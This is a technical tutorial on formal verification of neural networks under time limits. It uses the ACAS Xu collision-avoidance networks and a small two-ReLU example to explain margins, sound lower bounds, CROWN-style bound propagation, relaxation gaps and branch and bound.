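# Neural network verification under a fixed time budget: partial bounds, timeouts and when to accept an action

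## What a neural network verifier proves and what its answers mean

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a set, not just the inputs someone has tested. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then searches for either a proof that the condition holds across the whole set or an input that breaks it. The search can take seconds or days, so users normally set a time limit, called the budget. If the budget runs out before the search finishes, the verifier leaves a partial result, and how that result may be used depends on what the verifier was trying to prove.

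### A query about two aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises one aircraft, the ownship, how to turn when another, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented *Reluplex*, an early verifier, and used it to check ten properties of these prototype networks.

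Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six hidden layers with 300 units in total turn these into five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

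Under the fifth property in the list, the network should advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. This means the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left of the ownship's nose, and on a heading within about 0.005 radians of directly opposite the ownship's. The ownship flies at 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 400. For every combination of values in those ranges, strong right must have the lowest of the five scores.

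Testing cannot settle this, because the ranges contain infinitely many points. Katz and colleagues mention that an earlier certification method ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, and that even this many cannot rule out a fault between the tested points of a continuous function.

A proof would establish only the ordering of five scores inside one five-dimensional box. It would not show that turning hard right avoids the collision, a question that Katz and colleagues left to future work. A refutation shows only that a network violates the property as written, which may not be a fault in the network. Their second property required that clear of conflict never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, and it failed on 35 of the 36 networks they checked. These failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous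 advisory, which the property had not allowed for. The counterexample to the eighth property did expose a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining.

### From a property to a margin

The first step in verification is to express the property as a margin, a number computed from the network's output for a given input that is above zero exactly when the property holds for that input. The worst-case margin is the smallest margin over all inputs in the set, so the property holds for the whole set exactly when the worst-case margin is above zero.

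For the strong-right query, take one rival advisory at a time and subtract the strong-right score from the rival's score. The difference is positive when strong right beats that rival. There are four rivals, hence four differences, and the margin is the smallest of them:

margin(x) = min over rivals r of [score of r at x − score of strong right at x]

Suppose that at one input strong right scores 1.0, weak right 1.3, clear of conflict 1.9, weak left 2.2 and strong left 2.4. The other four scores exceed strong right's by 0.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4, so the margin is 0.3 and weak right is the closest alternative. At another point of the box, a different action may be the closest. A tie gives a margin of zero, which counts here as a failure.

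Most of the literature uses image classifiers, where the highest score wins, so the subtraction is reversed. A typical robustness property requires that a correctly classified image keep its class under every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. With ten classes, this gives nine margins, each the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival, and the property holds if the worst case of all nine is above zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, point out that these margins are linear functions of the outputs. They can therefore be added to the network as a last layer, and the verifier then has to minimise a single function over the input set.

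Because strong right has to beat every rival, a verifier can treat the query as four separate problems and take the smallest answer. Properties built on "or" are harder to prove. The third ACAS Xu property says that when the intruder is directly ahead and closing, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score. A single lower-scoring rival is enough to satisfy this, so the margin is the largest of four differences instead of the smallest. Different rivals may score lower than clear of conflict in different parts of the box, so the property can hold even if no single difference is positive throughout. A verifier may have to split the box into pieces to prove this. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this treatment in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, in 2025 and 2026. On each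 piece, the verifier needs to prove only one difference positive for an "or", but it must prove every part of an "and". Any mixture of the two can be rewritten as an "and" of "or" clauses.

### Two bounds that do different work

Computing the worst-case margin exactly often takes too long, so a verifier computes upper and lower bounds on it. The margin at any input in the set is an upper bound, because the worst-case margin is the smallest over the whole set, so finding one takes only a single run of the network. To prove a lower bound, the verifier must show that no input in the set has a smaller margin. Verifiers usually do this by replacing the network with a simpler function that never exceeds it.

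If the lower bound on the margin is above zero, the property is true, however loose the bound is. A lower bound of 0.05 proves the property just as well as one of 0.2. If some input in the set has a margin at or below zero, the property is false. If the verifier has found neither a positive lower bound nor such an input, the property remains undecided.

If the lower bound is −0.4 and the smallest observed margin is 0.3, the worst-case margin lies somewhere between them, and the property may be comfortably true or clearly false. The −0.4 reflects both the network's real worst case and the pessimism of the approximation, and the two can't be separated from that number alone. Wang and colleagues likewise note that a negative lower bound from an incomplete verifier leaves the sign of the true minimum open. Even a million further tests with positive margins could only lower the upper bound of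 0.3 towards the true minimum, and an upper bound above zero proves neither that the property holds nor that it fails.

Trying to refute a property often takes less computation than trying to prove it. The usual α,β-CROWN pipeline, as Li and colleagues describe it for control problems, starts by searching for a counterexample. The search takes a large batch of candidate inputs, repeatedly nudges each one in the direction that lowers its margin, and moves it back into the permitted set whenever it strays outside. If the search finds no counterexample, the verifier computes a lower bound in one quick pass. It starts splitting the problem into parts only if that bound is inconclusive.

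### Sound, complete and anytime

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time, it always proves or refutes the property. An incomplete verifier may fail to do either, even with unlimited time, because its approximation is too coarse for the query and cannot be refined.

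A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer eventually, but not within any particular time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' description of the verifier PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it gives a true or false result "given enough time". Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is also complete, yet in their experiments it timed out on the first ACAS Xu property for 4 of the 45 networks and on the seventh property altogether.

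With a time limit, a complete verifier is incomplete in practice, because it can run out of time before it reaches an answer. A longer budget can help with that, but not when an incomplete verifier fails because of its approximation. In both cases, the verifier returns "unknown" at the deadline. Time limits are normal in neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a single competition problem as a network, a property and a timeout.

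The result of a stopped run depends on how the verifier works. A procedure that can only answer yes or no may have no result after an hour of work. An anytime method has a valid result whenever someone interrupts it, and more time tends to improve that result. Wang and colleagues describe their verifier as working this way, though they don't call it "anytime". It divides the query into parts and computes a lower bound for each, and if it stops early, it can still return a sound lower bound from the parts explored so far.

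### Why the search can explode

The hidden units in the ACAS Xu networks are ReLUs, short for rectified linear units. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of values from the previous layer and outputs max(0, z). The unit is active when z is positive and outputs z unchanged, and it is inactive when z is negative and outputs zero. Because each case is linear, if it were fixed which units were active, the whole network would be one linear function, and linear programming could quickly find its minimum over the inputs that produce that pattern of active units.

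For many units, the input set fixes in advance whether the unit is active or inactive. If a unit's input is z = a + b, with a and b each between 0.2 and 1, then z is at least 0.4 and the unit is always active. If a and b range from −1 to 1 instead, z ranges from −2 to 2 and the unit is unstable, meaning its input can be negative or positive over the set. The verifier must then approximate the unit or consider both cases. Two unstable units give four combinations, and ten give 1,024. If all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

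Katz and colleagues argued that no method is likely to avoid this growth on every query. They claimed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds them quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them. Katz and colleagues translated a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which is an "or" of three terms. If the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 when true and 0 when false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise, and computing it takes one ReLU. The network adds up the results for n clauses, and requiring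 a total of n means that every clause must hold. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the published proof. It did not limit the size of the numbers a solution might need, and the step meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 failed to do so. For example, an input of 0.5 passes the test in the original construction. They repaired both parts, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so keeping a network shallow does not avoid the hardness in general.

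The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks and properties, so a query about a network trained to give turning advice, which does not encode a 3-SAT problem, may be easier. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. A stable ReLU is a linear function over the input set, so the number of unstable ReLUs affects the difficulty much more than the size of the network does.

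In 2017, Reluplex proved the strong-right property after 58,914 case splits, nested at most 46 deep, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed the state of all the others. The strong-right proof still took nearly five and a half hours. They also tested whether one ACAS Xu network's advisory stayed the same within a distance δ of each of five chosen inputs. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at δ = 0.1. Verifiers have since become far faster, but the spread between easy and hard queries on one network is a reason not to predict run time from the network's size alone.

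According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier needs a branching search that is exponential in the worst case, while an incomplete verifier computes an approximation in polynomial time but is not guaranteed to give an answer.

### Why "unsat" is the good answer

Newcomers who run a verifier on a standard benchmark tend to misread its output, because the word for success is "unsat". The reason lies in how people write the queries. A file in VNN-LIB, the field's common query language, describes a counterexample, and not the property that the user wants. For the strong-right query it lists the five input ranges and then states that some rival scores at or below strong right. With Y4 as the strong-right score and Y0 to Y3 as the others, the last line would read:

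`(assert (or (<= Y0 Y4) (<= Y1 Y4) (<= Y2 Y4) (<= Y3 Y4)))`

The verifier then searches for an input that satisfies all the constraints in the file. It answers "sat" (satisfiable) if such an input exists, which means the property is false, and "unsat" if none exists, which means the property holds. This convention comes from general-purpose logic solvers. Reluplex used it in 2017, and VNN-COMP uses it today.

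| What the run established | Evidence | VNN-LIB answer | α,β-CROWN's Python interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property holds on the whole set | Lower bound above zero, or every case ruled out | unsat | verified |
| The property fails | An input with margin at or below zero | sat | falsified |
| Neither | Anything else, including a timeout | unknown or timeout | unknown |

Negating a property also swaps "and" with "or". Strong right must beat the first rival *and* the second and so on, but a counterexample needs only the first rival *or* the second or any other to do at least as well. VNN-LIB files describe the counterexample, whereas some tools take the condition that ought to hold, as in the Python interface that Li and colleagues document. Anyone who copies an inequality from one format to the other without negating it will check the wrong property.

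Until recently, the VNN-LIB format itself could lead to errors. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) observe in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 had no formal syntax, so solvers came to accept incompatible variants. It also had no formal definition of the mathematical problem that a file represents. Version 2.0 supplies both, and every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 was available in it.

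The two definite answers also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. A "sat" answer comes with an input, and anyone can run the network on that input and look at the scores. When verifiers disagree in the competition, Ladner and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the verifier that reports a violation. An "unsat" answer has no single input to rerun, so a user who accepts it relies on the verifier being sound.

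## Computing a first sound bound

If the deadline arrives before a verifier has computed any lower bound, the run has proved nothing. The first job is therefore to get a valid bound quickly, even a poor one. The cheapest methods need one or a few passes through the network, and a network with two ReLUs is enough to show how they work and where they fall short. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and its margin is

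margin = 2.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

When both ReLUs are active, their outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is active, its output is also at most 2. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.5, for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the property is true. A verifier has to prove this without being given the worst-case margin.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation replaces each number in the network with a range that must contain it. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of the range for each input with a positive weight and the high end for each input with a negative weight. It makes the opposite choices to find the highest value. A ReLU turns any negative end of a range into zero.

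In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2. The margin is then at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is valid, but it does not prove the property.

The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. The first outputs 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, so no input makes both output 2. Intervals lose accuracy even on linear steps. The sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but adding the two ranges gives −4 to 4. According to Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, all the other methods they consider represent linear layers exactly and lose accuracy only at the activations.

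### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, the 2018 method on which α,β-CROWN builds, bounds the margin from below by a linear function of the inputs. To do this, it encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the ReLU's graph. The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line between those points. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin. It is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative. Stable ReLUs need no approximation.

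Li and colleagues describe the calculation as running backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU with one of its lines. A ReLU with a positive coefficient gets the lower line, and one with a negative coefficient gets the upper line, so that the result never exceeds the true margin.
3. Write each ReLU's input in terms of the previous layer's outputs and collect the terms.
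4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smallest.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1. Both ReLUs have negative coefficients and therefore get this line:

margin ≥ 2.5 − [0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1] − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1] = 0.5 − x₁

The x₂ terms cancel, and the smallest value is −0.5, at x₁ = 1. This is 1 higher than the interval bound but still negative, so the verifier has not proved the property.

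All of the improvement comes from step 3. Before that substitution, the bound is 0.5 − 0.5z₁ − 0.5z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the two ReLU inputs. Each can be as large as 2, so stopping there would give −1.5 again. That is still a valid bound, so an unfinished backward pass can be useful if the verifier already has ranges for the layer it has reached.

### Improving the slopes

The slope α matters when a ReLU has a positive coefficient. It did not affect the example because the bound used the upper lines for both ReLUs. For instance, max(0, z) − 0.5z equals half the absolute value of z, so its true minimum for z between −2 and 2 is 0. Replacing the ReLU with αz gives (α − 0.5)z, whose minimum over the same range is −2|α − 0.5|. This bound is −1 when α is 0 or 1, and exactly 0 when α is 0.5. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some are much tighter than others.

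*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this freedom in the method now called α-CROWN. The method computes a bound, works out how a small change in each slope would affect it, and moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope leaves the interval from 0 to 1, the method moves it back to the nearest end. It then repeats the process with the new slopes. This is gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains neural networks, but it adjusts the slopes and keeps the network's weights fixed.

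In exact arithmetic, stopping α-CROWN early still gives a sound bound, because every set of slopes gives a valid one. However, a step can make the bound worse. In the small example, the bound initially rises by 2 for each unit of α. Starting from α = 0 with a step size of 0.2, the first step therefore moves α to 0.4 and improves the bound from −1 to −0.2. The second step overshoots to α = 0.8, and the bound falls to −0.6. A program stopped at that point should report −0.2. Keeping the best bound so far takes one comparison per step and makes α-CROWN an anytime method.

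In deeper networks, slope updates can also improve the ranges l and u that the upper lines depend on. A narrower range gives an upper line closer to the ReLU. At z = 0, where the ReLU outputs zero, the line is 1 too high for a range of −2 to 2 but only 0.5 too high for −1 to 1. The verifier can compute these ranges by running the same backward calculation from each hidden unit, as if that unit were the output. The ranges then depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so better slopes there give closer upper lines in later layers.

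This is how α-CROWN can find a tighter bound than linear programming, the standard alternative, which needs more computation. A linear program encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle formed by the upper line and the two lower lines with α = 0 and α = 1, then finds the lowest margin consistent with all the triangles. For fixed ranges, the best possible slopes give the same bound as the linear program. In an illustration by Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN's bound started well below the linear program's but soon passed it, because α-CROWN could also improve the ranges. A second linear program that used the improved ranges gave a slightly tighter bound still. Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, but Xu and colleagues report that on a GPU it can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

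### What a pass costs

A backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training, according to Li and colleagues. For a fully connected network, this time is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so doubling the number of layers doubles it, and doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples it.

Computing the ranges of all the hidden units this way takes much more computation than the final pass from the output. If the 300 hidden units of an ACAS Xu network form six layers of 50, the network has about 13,000 weights, and one backward pass from the output takes about that many multiplications. Ranges for the first hidden layer come directly from the input box. The other 250 units need their own backward passes, which take about 1.3 million multiplications for the lower ends and as many again for the upper ends. The total is about 200 times the number in the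 final pass. For L hidden layers of n units, the number of multiplications grows as Ln² for the final pass and as L²n³ for the full set of ranges. A verifier can save time by using interval propagation for some of the ranges, though this loosens the upper lines. It can also skip any unit that the intervals already show to be stable.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states that the total running time grows linearly with the number of passes. Twenty rounds of slope updates therefore take about twenty times as long as one. The time depends mainly on the size of the network and hardly at all on how difficult the property is to prove. This makes a first bound much easier to schedule against a deadline than a search whose length is unknown in advance.

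### Zonotopes and star sets

Zonotope methods work forwards through the network, writing each quantity as a constant plus multiples of variables that lie between −1 and 1. Different quantities can share these variables, which preserves some of the connections between them that intervals lose. Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable to cover its approximation error. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this approximation is equivalent to giving the ReLU's lower line the same slope as its upper line, which fixes α at u/(u − l).

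In the two-ReLU example, each ReLU output becomes 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5e, with its own error variable e. The margin is then 1.5 − x₁ − 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, and its minimum is −0.5, the same as CROWN's. Working forwards has the advantage of producing ranges for every hidden unit in a single pass, but the drawback of a fixed slope. That slope is ideal for max(0, z) − 0.5z on the range from −2 to 2, but Salman and colleagues note that CROWN and DeepPoly, a closely related method, can get better results by choosing the lower slope freely.

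Star sets also describe quantities through shared variables, but they allow arbitrary linear constraints between those variables, so they can represent the whole triangle around a ReLU. But the verifier has to solve linear programs to get tight ranges from them. In the example, the triangles again give a bound of −0.5.

### Why more passes may never close the gap

In the example, CROWN, zonotopes and the triangle relaxation all give a bound of −0.5, although the true worst-case margin is 0.5. This difference of 1 is the relaxation gap, the difference between the true worst case and the best bound a given approximation allows. More α-CROWN steps cannot reduce it here, because the calculation has no adjustable slope and the ranges of −2 to 2 are already exact. Closing the gap requires either a different approximation or splitting the problem into cases.

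Salman and colleagues tested how much this limit matters on image classifiers. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds possible when a verifier relaxes each activation separately. For each image, they looked for the largest perturbation under which they could still prove the classification. The optimal relaxation increased this size only slightly over a faster existing method, and attacks first succeeded at sizes 1.5 to 5 times larger. Some of that gap could exist because the attacks missed smaller perturbations that also change the classification. However, they also compared the proportion of images left unproved with results from an exact solver, and the optimal relaxation did not significantly close that gap either.

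Rewriting a network does not always make its bound exact. The function max(x, y) needs only one ReLU, since it equals y + max(0, x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the function's largest value is 1, but the upper line of the ReLU's triangle relaxation gives a bound of 1.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that this relaxation cannot exactly bound any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y).

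The limit applies to relaxations that treat a ReLU's input z as a single number. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids this limit by relating a ReLU's output to the separate quantities that make up z. Such constraints give the exact bound in the two-ReLU example. Because x₁ is at most 1, the first ReLU's output is at most 1 + x₂ and the second's is at most 1 − x₂. Their sum is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.

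### Bounding several neurons together

A verifier can also get past the limit by finding constraints that cover several ReLUs at once. In the example, it could check the four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs and find that the sum of the outputs never exceeds 2. Adding that constraint would again let it prove a margin of at least 0.5. With many neurons, there are too many combinations to check.

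*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) limits the computation by working with overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons. For each group, it encloses the possible inputs in a simpler shape and cuts that shape where a ReLU switches between active and inactive. It then bounds each piece, combines the pieces into one convex set, and adds the resulting constraints to a linear program. PRIMA proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34% more on tanh networks.

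Mao and colleagues prove that larger groups cannot close the gap for every network. In their example, the first layer maps inputs between −1 and 1 to

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

Later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are possible values of (u₁, u₂). A convex set that contains both also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0, so a relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot give a lower bound above 0, even if it considers every neuron in the layer together. No input produces that midpoint, and the true minimum is 1. Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large on other networks, and that treating any fixed number of layers jointly does not remove the problem. The two-ReLU example avoids this error because its margin is a linear function of a single hidden layer. Splitting the inputs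 into suitable regions restores exact bounds in general.

Computing joint constraints for the whole network may take too long, even where they would help. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons at a time, all from one layer. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from methods for deciding where to split a problem. Larger groups need much more computation, since the number of combinations to bound is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. On a small demonstration network, the joint constraints raised the lower bound from −0.15 to 0.1, enough to prove the property.

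They then added the method to Marabou, an existing verifier, and ran 344 robustness queries on networks that classify handwritten digits. Each query had a limit of 14,100 seconds, almost four hours. The table gives the number of queries solved, by proof or counterexample, with the mean solution time in brackets.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly only | Joint constraints for selected neurons | Joint constraints for nearly all neurons |
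|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |
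| All | 344 | 202 (751 s) | 301 (619 s) | 94 (4,622 s) |

The partial method solved 49% more queries than DeepPoly alone, with most of the gain on the eight-layer network. The mean times are harder to compare because each covers a different set of solved queries. For the 14-layer network, the mean rose from 16 to 1,321 seconds, but three additional queries solved close to the time limit could account for the whole increase. Shmuel and Katz find that DeepPoly alone is faster on dozens of easy queries, which don't need the extra constraints. Using joint constraints for nearly all neurons was usually too slow, but it solved every query on the network with bilinear and softmax layers.

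The experiments used small networks and ran on two processor cores without a GPU, and Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with PRIMA and β-CROWN to future work. The results support trying joint constraints when a fast bound has failed and minutes or hours remain. They provide little evidence about one-second deadlines. Even with almost four hours per query, Shmuel and Katz used the joint constraints only for the initial bound and returned to DeepPoly once Marabou began splitting the problem, because recomputing them after each split would have taken too long.

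## Tightening the bound by branch and bound until the deadline

CROWN proves that the two-ReLU network's margin is at least −0.5, but the true worst case is 0.5. Branch and bound closes such gaps by splitting the problem into subproblems, computing a bound for each, and splitting again wherever the bound is still too low. If the verifier keeps the right records, it can stop at any point and still have a valid bound for the whole problem.

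### The algorithm

Verifiers commonly split a problem in one of two ways. They can cut the range of one input in half, which narrows the ranges inside the network and brings the straight lines closer to each ReLU. Or they can choose an unstable ReLU and treat positive and negative values of its input as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs an approximation. Splitting inputs suits ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but Wang and colleagues note that it works less well as the number of inputs grows. For image classifiers with thousands of pixels, verifiers usually split ReLUs.

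The search then runs as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound for the whole problem. If it is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise, put the problem on a list of open subproblems.
2. Choose a batch of open subproblems, often those with the lowest bounds.
3. Split each one into two children.
4. Compute a lower bound for every child.
5. Run the network on promising inputs. If any has a margin at or below zero, the property fails.
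6. Discard the children whose bounds are above zero and put the others on the list.
7. If the list is empty, the property holds. If time or memory has run out, stop without a verdict. Otherwise, return to step 2.

A GPU can process a batch of subproblems at once. Wang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 for several networks and up to 4,096 for others, but only 8 for their largest network.

Step 5 can add almost no computation. Each lower bound is a linear function of the inputs, and the verifier has already computed where in the input box that function is smallest, so it can run the network there. That input may violate the child's split condition, but it still belongs to the original input set, so its margin is a valid upper bound for the whole problem. Li and colleagues also run a more thorough counterexample search on each subproblem, since violations may be easier to find in a smaller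 region.

If a property has several parts joined by "and", such as strong right beating all four other actions, the verifier adds each part to the list as a separate problem.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, describe branch and bound as a tree of subproblems. The leaves are the subproblems the verifier has not split, some proved and some still open. If the verifier splits every unstable ReLU on the way to a leaf, the network is linear there and the verifier can find the exact minimum. A negative minimum gives a counterexample. The method is therefore complete, but N unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ᴺ leaves. Wang and colleagues observe that most real runs either finish or time out before splitting every unstable ReLU.

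### The example, solved in two splits

The two-ReLU network has the margin 2.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose the verifier first splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂.

On the negative side, the first ReLU outputs zero. Using the upper line for the second gives

margin ≥ 2.5 − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1] = 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

which is at least 0.5. On the positive side, the first ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂, so

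margin ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1] = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

This falls to −0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The verifier has now settled half of the input square, but its bound for the whole square is still −0.5.

It next splits the open half on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The margin is exactly 2.5 − 2x₁ where this difference is positive and exactly 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ where it is negative. Both are at least 0.5, so the proof is complete.

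| Subproblem | Lower bound | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.5 | Splits it |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 | Discards it as proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −0.5 | Splits it |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 0.5 | Discards it as proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 | Discards it as proved |

Splitting on inputs also completes the proof in two splits, but the bound rises gradually, whereas the ReLU splits give no improvement at first and then the exact answer. Halving the range of x₁ gives bounds of 1.17 on the left and −0.17 on the right, so the overall bound rises immediately to −0.17. Halving the right side again gives 0.7 and 0.1, which raises the overall bound to 0.1, enough for the proof. If the verifier kept halving the piece next to x₁ = 1, the overall bound would rise to 0.28 and then 0.38, getting closer to 0.5 without ever reaching it.

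### Why the bound is valid at every step

The overall bound at any moment is the smallest lower bound among all the leaves. It is valid because of two facts that stay true throughout the search:

- Every input in the original set belongs to at least one leaf.
- Each leaf's lower bound is at or below the margin of every input in that leaf.

Every input belongs to some leaf, and its margin is at least that leaf's bound, which is at least the smallest leaf bound. This applies to the input with the worst-case margin, so the smallest leaf bound cannot exceed the worst-case margin.

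The first fact is true at the start, when the only leaf is the whole problem. A split keeps it true because every input in the parent satisfies the condition of at least one child. An input on the boundary may satisfy both, which is harmless. The second fact follows from the soundness of the bounding method. The argument doesn't depend on how the verifier chooses its splits or how many it has made. Wang and colleagues prove their verifier sound by the same reasoning.

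A child's own bound can be worse than its parent's. Consider max(0, z) − 0.5z again, with z = x₁ + x₂ between −2 and 2. A lower line with slope α = 0.5 gives the exact minimum of 0. If the verifier halves the range of x₂, z lies between −2 and 1 in one of the children. Starting that child with α = 0 gives a bound of −0.5, which is worse than the parent's 0. The child's inputs are a subset of the parent's, so the parent's bound also holds for the child, and the verifier should keep the larger of the two. With this rule, the overall bound can never fall as the search continues.

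An interruption in the middle of a batch needs more care. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode removes the chosen subproblems from the list before splitting them and computing the children's bounds. In the example, only one subproblem is open after the first split, so removing it for the second split empties the list while half the square is still unproved. A program that stopped then and treated an empty list as a proof would report a result it had not established. A safe implementation keeps each parent on the list until both children have valid bounds, then replaces it in a single step, so an interruption loses at most the work on the current batch.

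Between batches, the verifier needs to record:

- each open subproblem, with its split conditions and lower bound
- the smallest lower bound among the subproblems it has discarded
- the smallest margin it has observed, with the input that produced it

The second item matters only if the user wants a numerical bound as well as a verdict. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode computes the overall bound from the open subproblems alone. This is correct while any are open, because their bounds are lower than those of the discarded ones. Once the list is empty, the margin is proven to be above zero, but the verifier can't report whether the bound was 0.5 or 0.001 unless it stored the lowest bound among the discarded subproblems.

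### How β-CROWN uses a split

Splitting a ReLU makes it linear and excludes some of the inputs. Plain CROWN uses the linearity but still minimises over the whole input box. This made no difference in the example, but the excluded inputs are often the ones that make the bound low.

Suppose that a subproblem has the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and the verifier needs the largest value of x₁ + 0.5x₂. Over the whole square, the answer is 1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. But x₁ + x₂ is 2 there, so the point is not in the subproblem. β-CROWN brings in the condition through a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since x₁ + x₂ is never positive in the subproblem, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) can only increase the expression or leave it unchanged:

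x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂) = (1 − β)x₁ + (0.5 − β)x₂

The largest value of the right-hand side over the square is |1 − β| + |0.5 − β|, which is easy to compute for any β:

| β | Upper bound on x₁ + 0.5x₂ | Resulting lower bound on 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
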